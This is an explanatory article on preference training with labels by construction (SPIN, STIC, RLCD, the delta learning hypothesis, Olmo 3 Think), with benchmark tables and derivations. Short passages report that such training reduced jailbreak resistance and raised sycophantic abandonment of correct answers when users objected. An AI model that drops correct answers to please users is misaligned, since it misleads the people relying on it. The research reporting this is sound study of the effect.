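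Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used 50,000 prompts from its own SFT data. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later rounds less. Two more passes of ordinary SFT over the full dataset added no more than a point.

The gains shrink because the student's responses become more like the dataset's. Chen and colleagues proved that the process settles only when both sets of responses have the same distribution, so the quality of the dataset limits how good the student can become. The limit was fairly high in this experiment because OpenAI's models had written the dataset's conversations. SPIN doesn't need a judge, but it still needs a good source of chosen responses.

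Zephyr started from the same SFT model as SPIN and was trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. SPIN reached about the same average score after one round and a higher one after two.

### Damaged inputs

Even a capable model gives a poor answer if its input is unclear. *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to LLaVA-v1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. Its method, STIC, had the model describe each of 6,000 photographs twice. The model wrote the chosen description from the original photo and a detailed prompt that led it through the image step by step.

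The researchers produced the rejected description in one of two ways, picked at random. They either degraded the photo by lowering its resolution or distorting its colors, or left it unchanged and asked the model to include imaginary objects that would fit the scene. They then used both descriptions in training as if they were responses to an ordinary request to describe the original photo.

One photo shows a skier mid-jump. The chosen description mentions a blue and yellow jacket and a black helmet. The misleading prompt produced a description with snow-covered trees and two fluffy clouds. Given a version of the photo with distorted colors, the model described a purple jacket and a purple sky. Given a low-resolution version, it could say only that the person was "likely skiing or snowboarding". The purple jacket may be accurate for the distorted image, but it is wrong for the original photo.

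Deng and colleagues combined the DPO loss with an SFT term on the chosen descriptions. They then ran a short round of SFT on 5,000 older training examples with the model's own image descriptions added. The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 54.8 to 57.6, and to 58.7 when it described each image before answering.

They also tested SFT on only the chosen descriptions, in place of DPO. The table shows scores on science questions about images (ScienceQA), questions about text in images (TextVQA) and open-ended conversation (LLaVA-Bench).

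| Training | ScienceQA | TextVQA | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Chosen descriptions only | 71.8 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| Chosen and rejected descriptions | 75.3 | 65.2 | 79.2 |

Adding the rejected descriptions raised the scores by 2.5 points on average, more than half of the total gain. Some of this may be due to the change from SFT to DPO rather than to the content of the rejected descriptions.

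### Replacing the preference data of Tülu 3

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues tested whether pairs from two small models could replace the preference data of Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers had used a pool of strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to generate responses to about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o then scored the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response was labeled chosen and a lower-scoring one rejected.

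Geng and colleagues kept the same student, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the same prompts, minus some duplicates, but replaced all the responses. One small model wrote every chosen response, the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one, and no judge evaluated either. Geng and colleagues made three datasets this way and trained the student on each with DPO.

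The table shows the student's average on 11 benchmarks and its scores on four of them: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), AlpacaEval 2 (chat) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

| Preference data | Average | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 52.1 |
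| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 57.7 |
| Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o scores | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 56.1 |

All three datasets improved the student, and the best one matched the original data. Its 0.4-point lead is too small to mean much and comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. Over the other ten benchmarks, the two averages differ by less than 0.1 points. Geng and colleagues picked the best of five random seeds for this run, as Tülu 3's developers had done for theirs.

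The models that wrote the chosen responses were no better than the student overall. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, almost the same as the student before training, and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 55.5. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged only 45.8, but training on pairs with its responses as the chosen ones raised the student's average by 2.1 points.

However, all three weaker models beat the student on MATH, where Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and the student scored 31.2, so some of the student's improvement there may come from learning better solutions. GSM8K is a better test of whether a student can learn from weaker models, because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on it, about the same as the student, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored lower, at 66.2. The student still gained 5.5 points on GSM8K from the Llama pairs and 3.8 from the pairs in which Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the chosen responses.

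In one further run, GPT-4o relabeled the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and the student trained on these labels averaged 62.9, slightly less than when trained on the labels assigned by construction. In another, Geng and colleagues used the same two Qwen models to train OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a student from a different family. Its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on the judged preference data that its developers had used. Some later attempts to apply the recipe to other models failed.

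### What the recipe saves

Generating the responses with small models took about 6% of the computation required for the original data. Not using GPT-4o to judge responses also saved about $10,000.

These savings are large compared with the cost of DPO itself. Training an 8B model on 100,000 pairs takes four to six hours on one server with H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price *Olmo 3* uses in its cost estimate, this comes to less than $100 on an eight-GPU server. The full cost of training is higher because developers usually need many runs to find good settings.

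### Weaker resistance to jailbreaks

The 11 benchmarks don't measure safety, so Geng and colleagues tested it separately. They used three benchmarks that measure how well a model refuses unsafe requests and three that measure how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Higher scores are better.

| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
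| None | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o scores | 95.6 | 79.1 |

The dataset that produced the best general average also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen 2.5 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 to the smaller model's 71.1. The 3B model was better on most benchmarks, and DPO may have taught the student both differences.

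This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, and the student trained on their pairs still lost 8 points. The researchers suspect that the prompts are partly responsible, since all four datasets share them and all four made the student easier to jailbreak.

### Reasoning traces in Olmo 3 Think

Developers have since used the recipe to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before the final answer. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a small open model released in 2025, with a preference stage after SFT but no reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* cites SmolLM3 and Geng and colleagues' work as precedents for pairing models with different reasoning abilities. More recently, Instella-MoE's developers also used a large and a small model.

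Olmo 3 used this method for its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, because few open reasoning models make their full traces available. Tülu 3's approach, sampling from many models and judging the results, would have required a varied pool of them. Instead, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses to 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3-0.6B, about 50 times smaller, wrote the rejected ones.

The team filtered the chosen responses, removing, for example, those that named another company as the model's developer. They left the rejected responses unfiltered because they expected that mistakes in them could make the contrast more useful.

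The team first tried SFT on the chosen responses alone, using a 7B development version of the model. The table shows the model's average score over ten benchmarks and its scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Model | Average | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 80.3 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.1 | 11.2 | 34.4 |
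| Student before this stage | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| Student after SFT on chosen responses | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 |
| Student after DPO on both responses | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 |

SFT lowered the student's score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO with the same chosen responses raised its average. The team suggests that the chosen responses were worse than the traces the student had already learned from, which came mainly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, outscored the student on every benchmark, so a model's test scores don't reliably show whether its responses are worth imitating.

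The final 7B model went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. These are some of its scores after each stage:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
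| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

DPO brought large gains in programming, chat and harder mathematics, but the MATH score fell by 2 points. Scores on this benchmark typically vary by only about 0.25 points from run to run, so the drop is probably real. The 32B version's MATH score, however, rose from 95.6 to 95.9.

DPO also lowered the scores on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. The same happened at 32B, where IFEval fell from 83.9 to 80.6. Qwen3-32B scored 87.4 on IFEval and Qwen3-0.6B scored 62.3, so the pairs contained a difference in this skill, but the student did not learn it. Reinforcement learning, which included prompts with checkable instructions, later raised the scores above their levels before DPO.

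The team also tested whether the preference stage was still useful if reinforcement learning followed. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B model, with and without DPO first, and averaged ten benchmarks:

| Training after SFT | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71.9 |
| DPO only | 72.7 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO alone did slightly better than reinforcement learning alone, and using both worked best. Each result comes from a single evaluation, so the small differences are uncertain. In a separate test, each model had up to 32 attempts at every AIME problem. The DPO model solved more problems at least once than the SFT model, which suggests that DPO did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already solve.

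## What a label by construction rewards, and how often it is right

A label by construction depends only on which generator wrote each response, so it is wrong whenever the supposedly worse generator writes the better response. Even if every label were correct, the student could still learn to copy traits of the better generator that have nothing to do with quality.

### Fewer close pairs, more accurate labels

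RLCD gives up some difficult examples in exchange for more accurate labels, and Yang and colleagues illustrate this trade with a simple model. In their model, the quality of a response is a single number that varies around an average set by the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1. A judge misreads the quality of each response by a random error with the same standard deviation. The judge picks the better of two responses from the same prompt 75% of the time, but only 52.8% of the time when their quality differs by at most 0.2.

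Contrastive prompting uses no judge, and how often the label is right depends on the gap between the two prompts' averages. Yang and colleagues simulated a gap of 3 and found that the label was right for 57.4% of pairs whose two responses were within 0.2 of each other. The other figures in this table follow from the same assumptions.

| Source of the label | All pairs: label correct | Close pairs: label correct | Share of close pairs |
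|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, both responses from one prompt | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Construction, gap of 1 | 76% | 52% | 9% |
| Construction, gap of 2 | 92% | 55% | 4% |
| Construction, gap of 3 | 98% | 57% | 1% |

On close pairs, a label nobody checked can be more accurate than a judge's. If the two prompts produce responses of very different average quality, a pair comes out nearly equal only when the positive prompt has produced an unusually bad response and the negative prompt an unusually good one. Among these pairs, the positive response is slightly better more often than it is slightly worse, because being worse requires even more unusual responses.

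The last column, however, shows that close pairs almost disappear at a gap of 3, so the preference model has little chance to learn fine distinctions. Yang and colleagues suggest milder prompts for larger models, whose responses probably vary less in quality, so that the pairs do not all become trivial.

### How accurate the labels were in practice

Yang and colleagues checked each method's labels by training a separate reward model on human preferences and counting how often the labels matched the model's preferences.

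| Model that wrote the data | Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 44% | 56% |
| LLaMA-7B | RLCD | 54% | 68% |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 46% | 66% |
| LLaMA-30B | RLCD | 60% | 74% |

RLCD's labels were more accurate than the judge's every time, but well below 98%. In the simple model, 54% corresponds to a gap of 0.14 standard deviations and 74% to a gap of 0.9. At gaps this small, labels by construction are no more accurate on close pairs than the simple model's judge. RLCD's labels were more accurate than the real judge's because the real judge was much worse than the simple model's. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher than the table suggests, since the reward model was a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and its mistakes would usually pull the figures toward 50%.

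Labels based on model size have done better. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the responses in their best dataset, which labels responses from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. GPT-4o's choice matched the label for 80.5% of pairs. Geng and colleagues did not report this figure for their other datasets.

The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how far apart the two models are. Suppose that the quality of each model's responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the averages differ by d. The difference between one response from each model then has mean d and standard deviation √2·s, so the larger model's response is better with probability

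P = Φ(d / (√2·s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(0.86) is about 0.805, so d is about 0.86 × 1.41 × s, or 1.2 standard deviations. An average response from the 3B model would beat about 89% of the 1.5B model's responses.

This estimate assumes that GPT-4o is always right. If it made random mistakes on 10% of pairs, the labels would be 88% accurate and the gap would be about 1.7 standard deviations. But its mistakes are probably not random. The rejected responses in this dataset were longer on average (777 tokens against 709), and judges usually favor longer responses, which may have led GPT-4o to disagree with some correct labels. If GPT-4o and the 3B model shared a weakness, such as favoring confident wrong answers, the agreement would overstate the accuracy instead.

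When questions have known answers, labels can be checked without a judge. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked size-based labels this way for seven pairs of models. Three pairs answered grade-school math problems, and four answered questions that required several rounds of searching. Only 18% to 24% of the response pairs had one right answer and one wrong answer. In most of the others, both were wrong. Among the pairs with one right answer, the label was correct 84.5% to 89.1% of the time for search but only 66.3% to 66.8% for math. A filter that removed badly formatted chosen responses but kept badly formatted rejected ones may have raised the search figures.

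All three math datasets improved the student, Qwen3-8B, even though one in three labels was wrong. Its average over four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on which models wrote the pairs.

### Replacing the labels with a judge's

A more direct test is to keep the responses and change only the labels. Yang and colleagues had the RLAIF judge relabel RLCD's pairs and trained a second student on the new labels. GPT-4 then compared the two students' responses, and the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the student trained on the original labels.

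| Task | 7B data and judge | 30B data and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

At 7B, the judge's labels ruined good data. At 30B, they were about as good as labels by construction for harmlessness and helpfulness, and clearly better for outlines. Yang and colleagues note that a judge has to fit both responses into its context, so labels by construction might regain an advantage on much longer texts.

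When Geng and colleagues relabeled their pairs with GPT-4o, a far stronger judge, about one label in five changed, but the student's average score barely moved (62.9 against 63.4). Training on the judge's labels raised TruthfulQA from 57.7 to 62.4 but lowered MATH from 42.6 to 40.6. It also lowered AlpacaEval 2, probably because the student learned to write responses about 200 characters longer, and that benchmark corrects for length.

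The gradient of DPO helps explain why changing so many labels made so little difference. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so a wrong label roughly cancels a right one on a similar pair. If 80.5% of labels are right and the errors are random, the net gradient is 0.805 − 0.195, or 61% of what perfect labels would give, in the same direction. The disputed pairs are also likely to be those whose responses are close in quality, where the choice of label matters least.

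*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) compares labels by construction with verified ones on reasoning problems. In one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses, with correct solutions as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. DPO improved the student by a similar amount with either dataset. Because the responses also differed, some other advantage of the second dataset may have offset its weaker labels.

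### The reward that fits the labels best

Accuracy measures how well the labels track quality. Working out which reward would best predict the labels helps show what the student learns from them.

Suppose that for a prompt x, the chosen response comes from a generator with distribution p₊ and the rejected one from a generator with distribution p₋. Shuffle the two responses and call them y₁ and y₂. Either y₁ came from p₊ and y₂ from p₋, or the other way round. The probability that y₁ is the chosen one is therefore

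P(y₁ chosen) = p₊(y₁ | x) p₋(y₂ | x) / (p₊(y₁ | x) p₋(y₂ | x) + p₊(y₂ | x) p₋(y₁ | x))

Dividing the top and bottom by p₋(y₁ | x) p₋(y₂ | x) turns this into

P(y₁ chosen) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r(x, y) = log p₊(y | x) − log p₋(y | x)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the log-ratio of the two generators' probabilities as the reward. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so this reward fits the labels best, as does any reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. A response earns a high reward if the chosen generator is much more likely to write it than the rejected generator is, whether or not the response is good.

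DPO's implicit reward is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Setting this equal to r(x, y) plus a constant and solving for π gives the student that ideal training would produce:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))^(1/β)

With contrastive prompts, p₊ and p₋ are the same model given two different descriptions, and the difference between the two responses' rewards is exactly the score R that DLMA computes. Under ideal training, ordinary DPO would therefore reach a margin of R without DLMA's extra term. With β₁ = 0.2, that term raises the ideal margin to 1.2R, ignoring the limits it places on R. This is the same as using a slightly smaller β, which may be why the self-scored margin contributed less than the contrastive prompts did.

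### An example with three responses

Suppose the question "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" has only three possible answers: A is "three to four days", B is "about a week" and C is "two weeks". The table gives the probability of each answer under the two generators, the reference model and the student that ideal DPO would produce.

| Answer | Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Reward | Reference model | Student, β = 1 | Student, β = 0.1 |
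|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.99998 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.00002 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 | 0.3 | 0.04 | almost 0 |

For β = 1, each reference probability is multiplied by the ratio of the two generators' probabilities, giving 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for A, 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for B and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for C. Dividing these by their sum, 1.36, gives the student's probabilities. For β = 0.1, the ratios are first raised to the tenth power, so A's factor of 3 becomes 59,049.

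In this dataset, about 15% of the pairs with two different answers favor the worse one. For example, A is chosen over B in 18% of pairs, and B over A in 6%. The student can still learn the right order from these labels, but the errors determine how large the reward differences are. A is chosen in three out of four pairs that contain both, which fits a reward for A that is log 3, or 1.10, higher than B's. If A were always chosen, no finite difference would be large enough.

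### Going further than the chosen generator

The chosen generator gives answer A 60% of the time. A model trained with ideal DPO gives it 66% of the time with β = 1 and nearly always with β = 0.1. This amplification may explain how the DLMA student outperformed the original model when the original was given the positive prompt.

A smaller β makes the effect stronger because the required margin between two responses depends only on the generators. With β = 0.1, the student has to change its log-probabilities ten times as much as with β = 1 to reach the same margin. Its responses also lose nearly all their variety, which would matter more for a story than for a question about rice.

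### Every difference counts

The result would be the same if B were the correct answer and A were a mistake that the chosen generator made more often than the rejected one. Both generators write B equally often, so its reward is 0. With β = 0.1, the student would go from writing B 40% of the time to almost never writing it. Training rewards whatever the chosen generator does more often than the rejected one, including its errors, phrasing and formatting.

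In long responses, many small differences can together outweigh an important one. Suppose the chosen generator is three times as likely as the rejected one to produce a correct number, which adds 1.1 to the reward. If its usual way of writing also makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, that adds almost 10.

Label accuracy can help show when a student has learned to recognize the generator. If the chosen response is better in 80% of pairs, a student that judged only quality would rank the chosen response higher in about 80% of new pairs. A student that ranks it higher in 95% must also be using something else to recognize the generator. Curci and colleagues found that students ordered pairs from two fixed generators correctly far more often than judged pairs from many models, a difference of about 27%, but training on the fixed-generator pairs improved benchmark results less. They attribute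 this to shortcut features.

Generators can also differ in ways their developers did not intend. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, a model trained to search with another language model simulating the search engine. Training a student model to prefer the 7B version's responses over the 3B version's lowered its score on a difficult search benchmark by 1.3 points. They suspect that the two versions had trained against simulated search engines of different difficulty and learned different skills, so one was not simply a better version of the other.

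### What the formula assumes

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive the same log-ratio for the case where the reference model writes the chosen responses, which is the formula above with p₊ = π_ref. They also tested it on small artificial distributions, where they could construct a rejected generator for a known target. DPO came closer to the target than four other preference losses.

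Their proof assumes that the dataset covers every possible response and that what the student learns carries over to new ones. The formula also requires a student flexible enough to represent the result and training that continues until the loss is as low as possible. Real training meets none of these conditions. A typical dataset has one pair per prompt, and the student usually sees it only once or a few times. The student has to generalize from features that many responses share, and training stops long before its probabilities reach values such as 0.99998. Some generators break the first assumption completely. When Geng and colleagues paired Llama 3.2 3B with 1B, both models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Each model then has only one possible response to a prompt, and the ratio is undefined for any other response.

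The variant of DPO that divides by response length also has a different optimum. The formula is best read as the direction in which training pushes the student. How far the student moves depends on β and the length of training.

Won and colleagues turn the formula around to ask which rejected generator would lead DPO to a particular target π*. When the reference model writes the chosen responses, the answer is

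p₋(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_ref(y | x) / π*(y | x))^β

The ideal rejected generator makes the reference model's faults somewhat worse. Suppose that training should turn the reference model in the rice example, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, into the chosen generator from the table, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 1, the rejected generator should have probabilities of about 0.09, 0.34 and 0.57. With β = 0.1, they should be about 0.27, 0.40 and 0.33, which are close to the reference model's own. A much worse generator would in theory make the student overshoot the target, but in practice training ends so early that a larger contrast may be needed to move the student at all. Nobody can use this recipe exactly, because it requires the target model's probabilities, which training is supposed to find.

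### Using the ratio without training on it

If the labels reward the log-ratio, a developer can also compute it directly. *Dr. SoW* (2024) does this with existing models, scoring each response by how much more probable it is under a strong model than under a weak one, and uses the scores to label preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on these labels matched GPT-4 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The ratio must therefore track quality fairly well for some pairs of models. Adapting it to a particular area, such as safety or reasoning, improved it further, which suggests that the plain ratio also picks up differences irrelevant to the task.

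Contrastive decoding, a method from 2022, applies a similar ratio while a model generates text. At each step, it favors tokens with a high log-ratio between the probabilities assigned by a large model and a small one. Neither model needs further training, but both have to run for every response. DPO does the extra computation once, during training, and afterward only the student runs.

The ratio alone is unreliable for rare tokens. If the large model gives a nonsensical word a probability of 0.0001 and the small model gives it 0.000001, the ratio is 100, far above the ratio of 3 for the correct answer about rice. Contrastive decoding is therefore limited to tokens that are reasonably likely under the large model, typically at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. In the DPO formula, the factor π_ref similarly reduces the probability of responses that the reference model rarely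 produces, but it protects less than a fixed cutoff. With β = 0.1, a ratio of 100 becomes a factor of 10²⁰, enough to make even a very improbable response common if training reached its optimum.

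## Learning from the difference between two weak responses

Under the log-ratio formula, a student can go beyond the generator that wrote its chosen responses. Geng and colleagues proposed that a student can improve this way even if it starts out better than both generators. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, with "delta" meaning the quality gap.

### The hypothesis

Let μ(x, y) be the utility of response y to prompt x, which can be any measure of quality, and let M be the student. According to the hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs, with μ(x, y_c) greater than μ(x, y_r), that meet two conditions:

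1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than what M can already write, so SFT on it makes M worse or at best doesn't help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair improves M beyond μ(x, y_c).

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a failed training run doesn't refute it, and a successful one doesn't show how common they are.

It can also be hard to tell whether a dataset meets the low-utility condition, since SFT can hurt performance even when a stronger model wrote the responses, as it did in Olmo 3. Geng and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they directly controlled the quality of the chosen responses.

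### Preferring three bold sections to two

In the simpler experiment, utility was the number of bold section headings in a response. The student was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote 5.9 bold sections on average when a prompt ended with "Include bolded sections in your response." To make the training data, the researchers had the same model write responses with an exact number of bold sections and checked the count automatically. They trained the student on 16,384 examples in several ways and counted the bold sections in its responses to new prompts.

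| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section responses lowered the student's section count toward three, but DPO with the same kind of response as the chosen one raised it to 81.1. Two controls rule out the explanation that DPO always adds bold text. Reversing the labels lowered the count to 1.1, and using three-section responses as both chosen and rejected barely changed it.

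The result meets both conditions of the hypothesis, but the responses were not good. In one example, the student's answer to a question about a tour guide's route had five headings before training and 89 afterward. The later answer also put nearly every word in bold, including "the" and "of", and the explanation between the headings had become hard to follow.

No response in the training pairs had more than three bold sections, so the data gave no information about whether 80 sections are better or worse than 6. The log-ratio formula is also undefined for responses with more than three, since neither generator ever writes one. The student generalized from "three is better than two" to "more is better". The researchers also chose the training settings by results on held-out prompts. If they ranked the settings by the number of sections, they favored the most extreme student.

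The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO can learn a direction from two weak examples, but it also shows that the student may move too far in that direction. SFT can overshoot too, with an average of 24.6 sections after training on nine-section responses, but it did not reverse the direction of the data.

A model can also learn a trait this way that nobody meant to teach. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from about 12% to 35% after DPO with Qwen3-32B responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B responses as rejected. With the labels reversed, it fell to 0.6%. They found no pair in the data that openly showed this behavior.

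### Preferring one's own answers to a smaller model's

The other controlled experiment used general quality instead of a formatting count. Geng and colleagues had the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer 50,000 prompts with greedy decoding. These answers became the chosen responses, so none was better than the student's own normal output. The rejected responses came from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives the student's average on eight benchmarks and three of the individual scores (BigBench Hard tests general reasoning).

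| Training | Average | GSM8K | IFEval | BigBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 72.7 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 | 84.2 | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 72.1 |

The results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the gain is only 0.4 points. Seven of the eight scores rose, most by less than a point. Half of the total improvement comes from IFEval, a noisy benchmark. In *Olmo 3*'s evaluations, which sample responses at random, the same model's IFEval scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

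The comparison between the two label orders is more convincing because both runs used the same responses and algorithm. Their final scores differed by 1.1 points. The experiment had no control in which chosen and rejected responses did not consistently differ, such as pairs labeled at random, so it does not show how much DPO would have changed the scores in that case.

### The UltraFeedback pilot

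Geng and colleagues had formed the hypothesis after a pilot study with UltraFeedback-Weak, their filtered dataset of responses from older models. The gains from DPO are small next to the damage from SFT on the chosen responses:

| Student | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the 8B student fell from 24.9 to 8.9 after SFT and rose to 26.3 after DPO. The pilot suggests that weak responses are safer as one side of a comparison than as examples to imitate. It is much weaker evidence that they make a strong student better.

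Gains were larger in the Tülu 3 comparison, where the best pairs from small models added 6.2 points. That student had been trained with SFT but not on preferences, while Llama's instruct models had already had both kinds of training. A student with no preference training probably improves more from any reasonable set of pairs. The same pairs also added 5.2 points with SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model, so the result didn't depend on DPO.

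### A theorem about two weak teachers

To explain how two weak sources could improve a stronger student, Geng and colleagues proved a theorem about logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that answers yes-or-no questions by computing a weighted sum.

**Models as arrows.** Each question is a list of d numbers, x, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A model is a list of d weights, θ, and it answers "yes" if the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩ is at least zero. One list of weights, θ*, always gives the right answer. We can picture θ and θ* as arrows in d-dimensional space.

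**Accuracy as an angle.** A model gets a question wrong only if x falls between the model's dividing line and the true one. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − (its angle to θ*)/180°, so a model at 90° is right half the time. The proof uses α, the cosine of this angle, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses.

The chosen answer to each question comes from a teacher model θ_c, and the rejected answer comes from a less accurate teacher, θ_r. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the teachers agree, these effects cancel and the student's weights don't change. The update adds a multiple of x to the weights if only θ_c answers "yes", and subtracts a multiple of x if only θ_r does.

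**The average update.** Averaged over all questions, these steps point in the direction

v = θ_c − θ_r

where both arrows have been scaled to length 1. The student moves along a straight line from its starting point, θ₀, in the direction v. The part of v that points toward the truth has length α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of v points sideways, and comes from the teachers' errors.

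**The condition.** Moving along v improves the student at first if

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · n > 0

which the paper calls condition C1. The first term is the useful signal. In the second, n is the overlap (the dot product) between the student's own error and the sideways part of v, with the student's arrow also scaled to length 1. A positive n means that training makes the student's existing errors larger.

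### Condition C1 with numbers

Suppose that the student is right 80% of the time, the chosen teacher 70% and the rejected teacher 60%.

| Model | Accuracy | Angle to the truth | Cosine α | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 80% | 36° | 0.809 | 0.588 |
| Chosen teacher | 70% | 54° | 0.588 | 0.809 |
| Rejected teacher | 60% | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |

The useful signal is (0.588 − 0.309) × (1 − 0.809²) = 0.279 × 0.345, or about 0.096. What happens next depends on the errors:

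- If neither teacher's error overlaps with the student's, n is 0 and κ is 0.096. Training helps, although both teachers are worse than the student.
- If the chosen teacher's error points partly the same way as the student's, with a cosine of 0.5 between them, n is 0.588 × 0.809 × 0.5 = 0.238. Then κ is 0.096 − 0.809 × 0.238 = −0.096, and training makes the student worse.
- If the rejected teacher shares the student's error to the same degree instead, n is −0.280 and κ rises to 0.32. Moving away from that teacher corrects some of the student's own mistakes.

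Swapping the teachers reverses v and changes the sign of κ, which matches the experiments, where reversing the labels was harmful. If the two teachers are equally accurate, the useful signal disappears and only noise is left.

The useful signal also shrinks as the student gets better. For a student with 95% accuracy, the factor 1 − α₀² is 0.024, so the same two teachers provide a signal a fourteenth as strong.

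### Why many dimensions help

The theorem would be of little use if teachers usually shared the student's errors. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, so they are almost always close to perpendicular when d is large. If the teachers' errors are random, n is therefore close to zero, while the useful signal does not depend on d.

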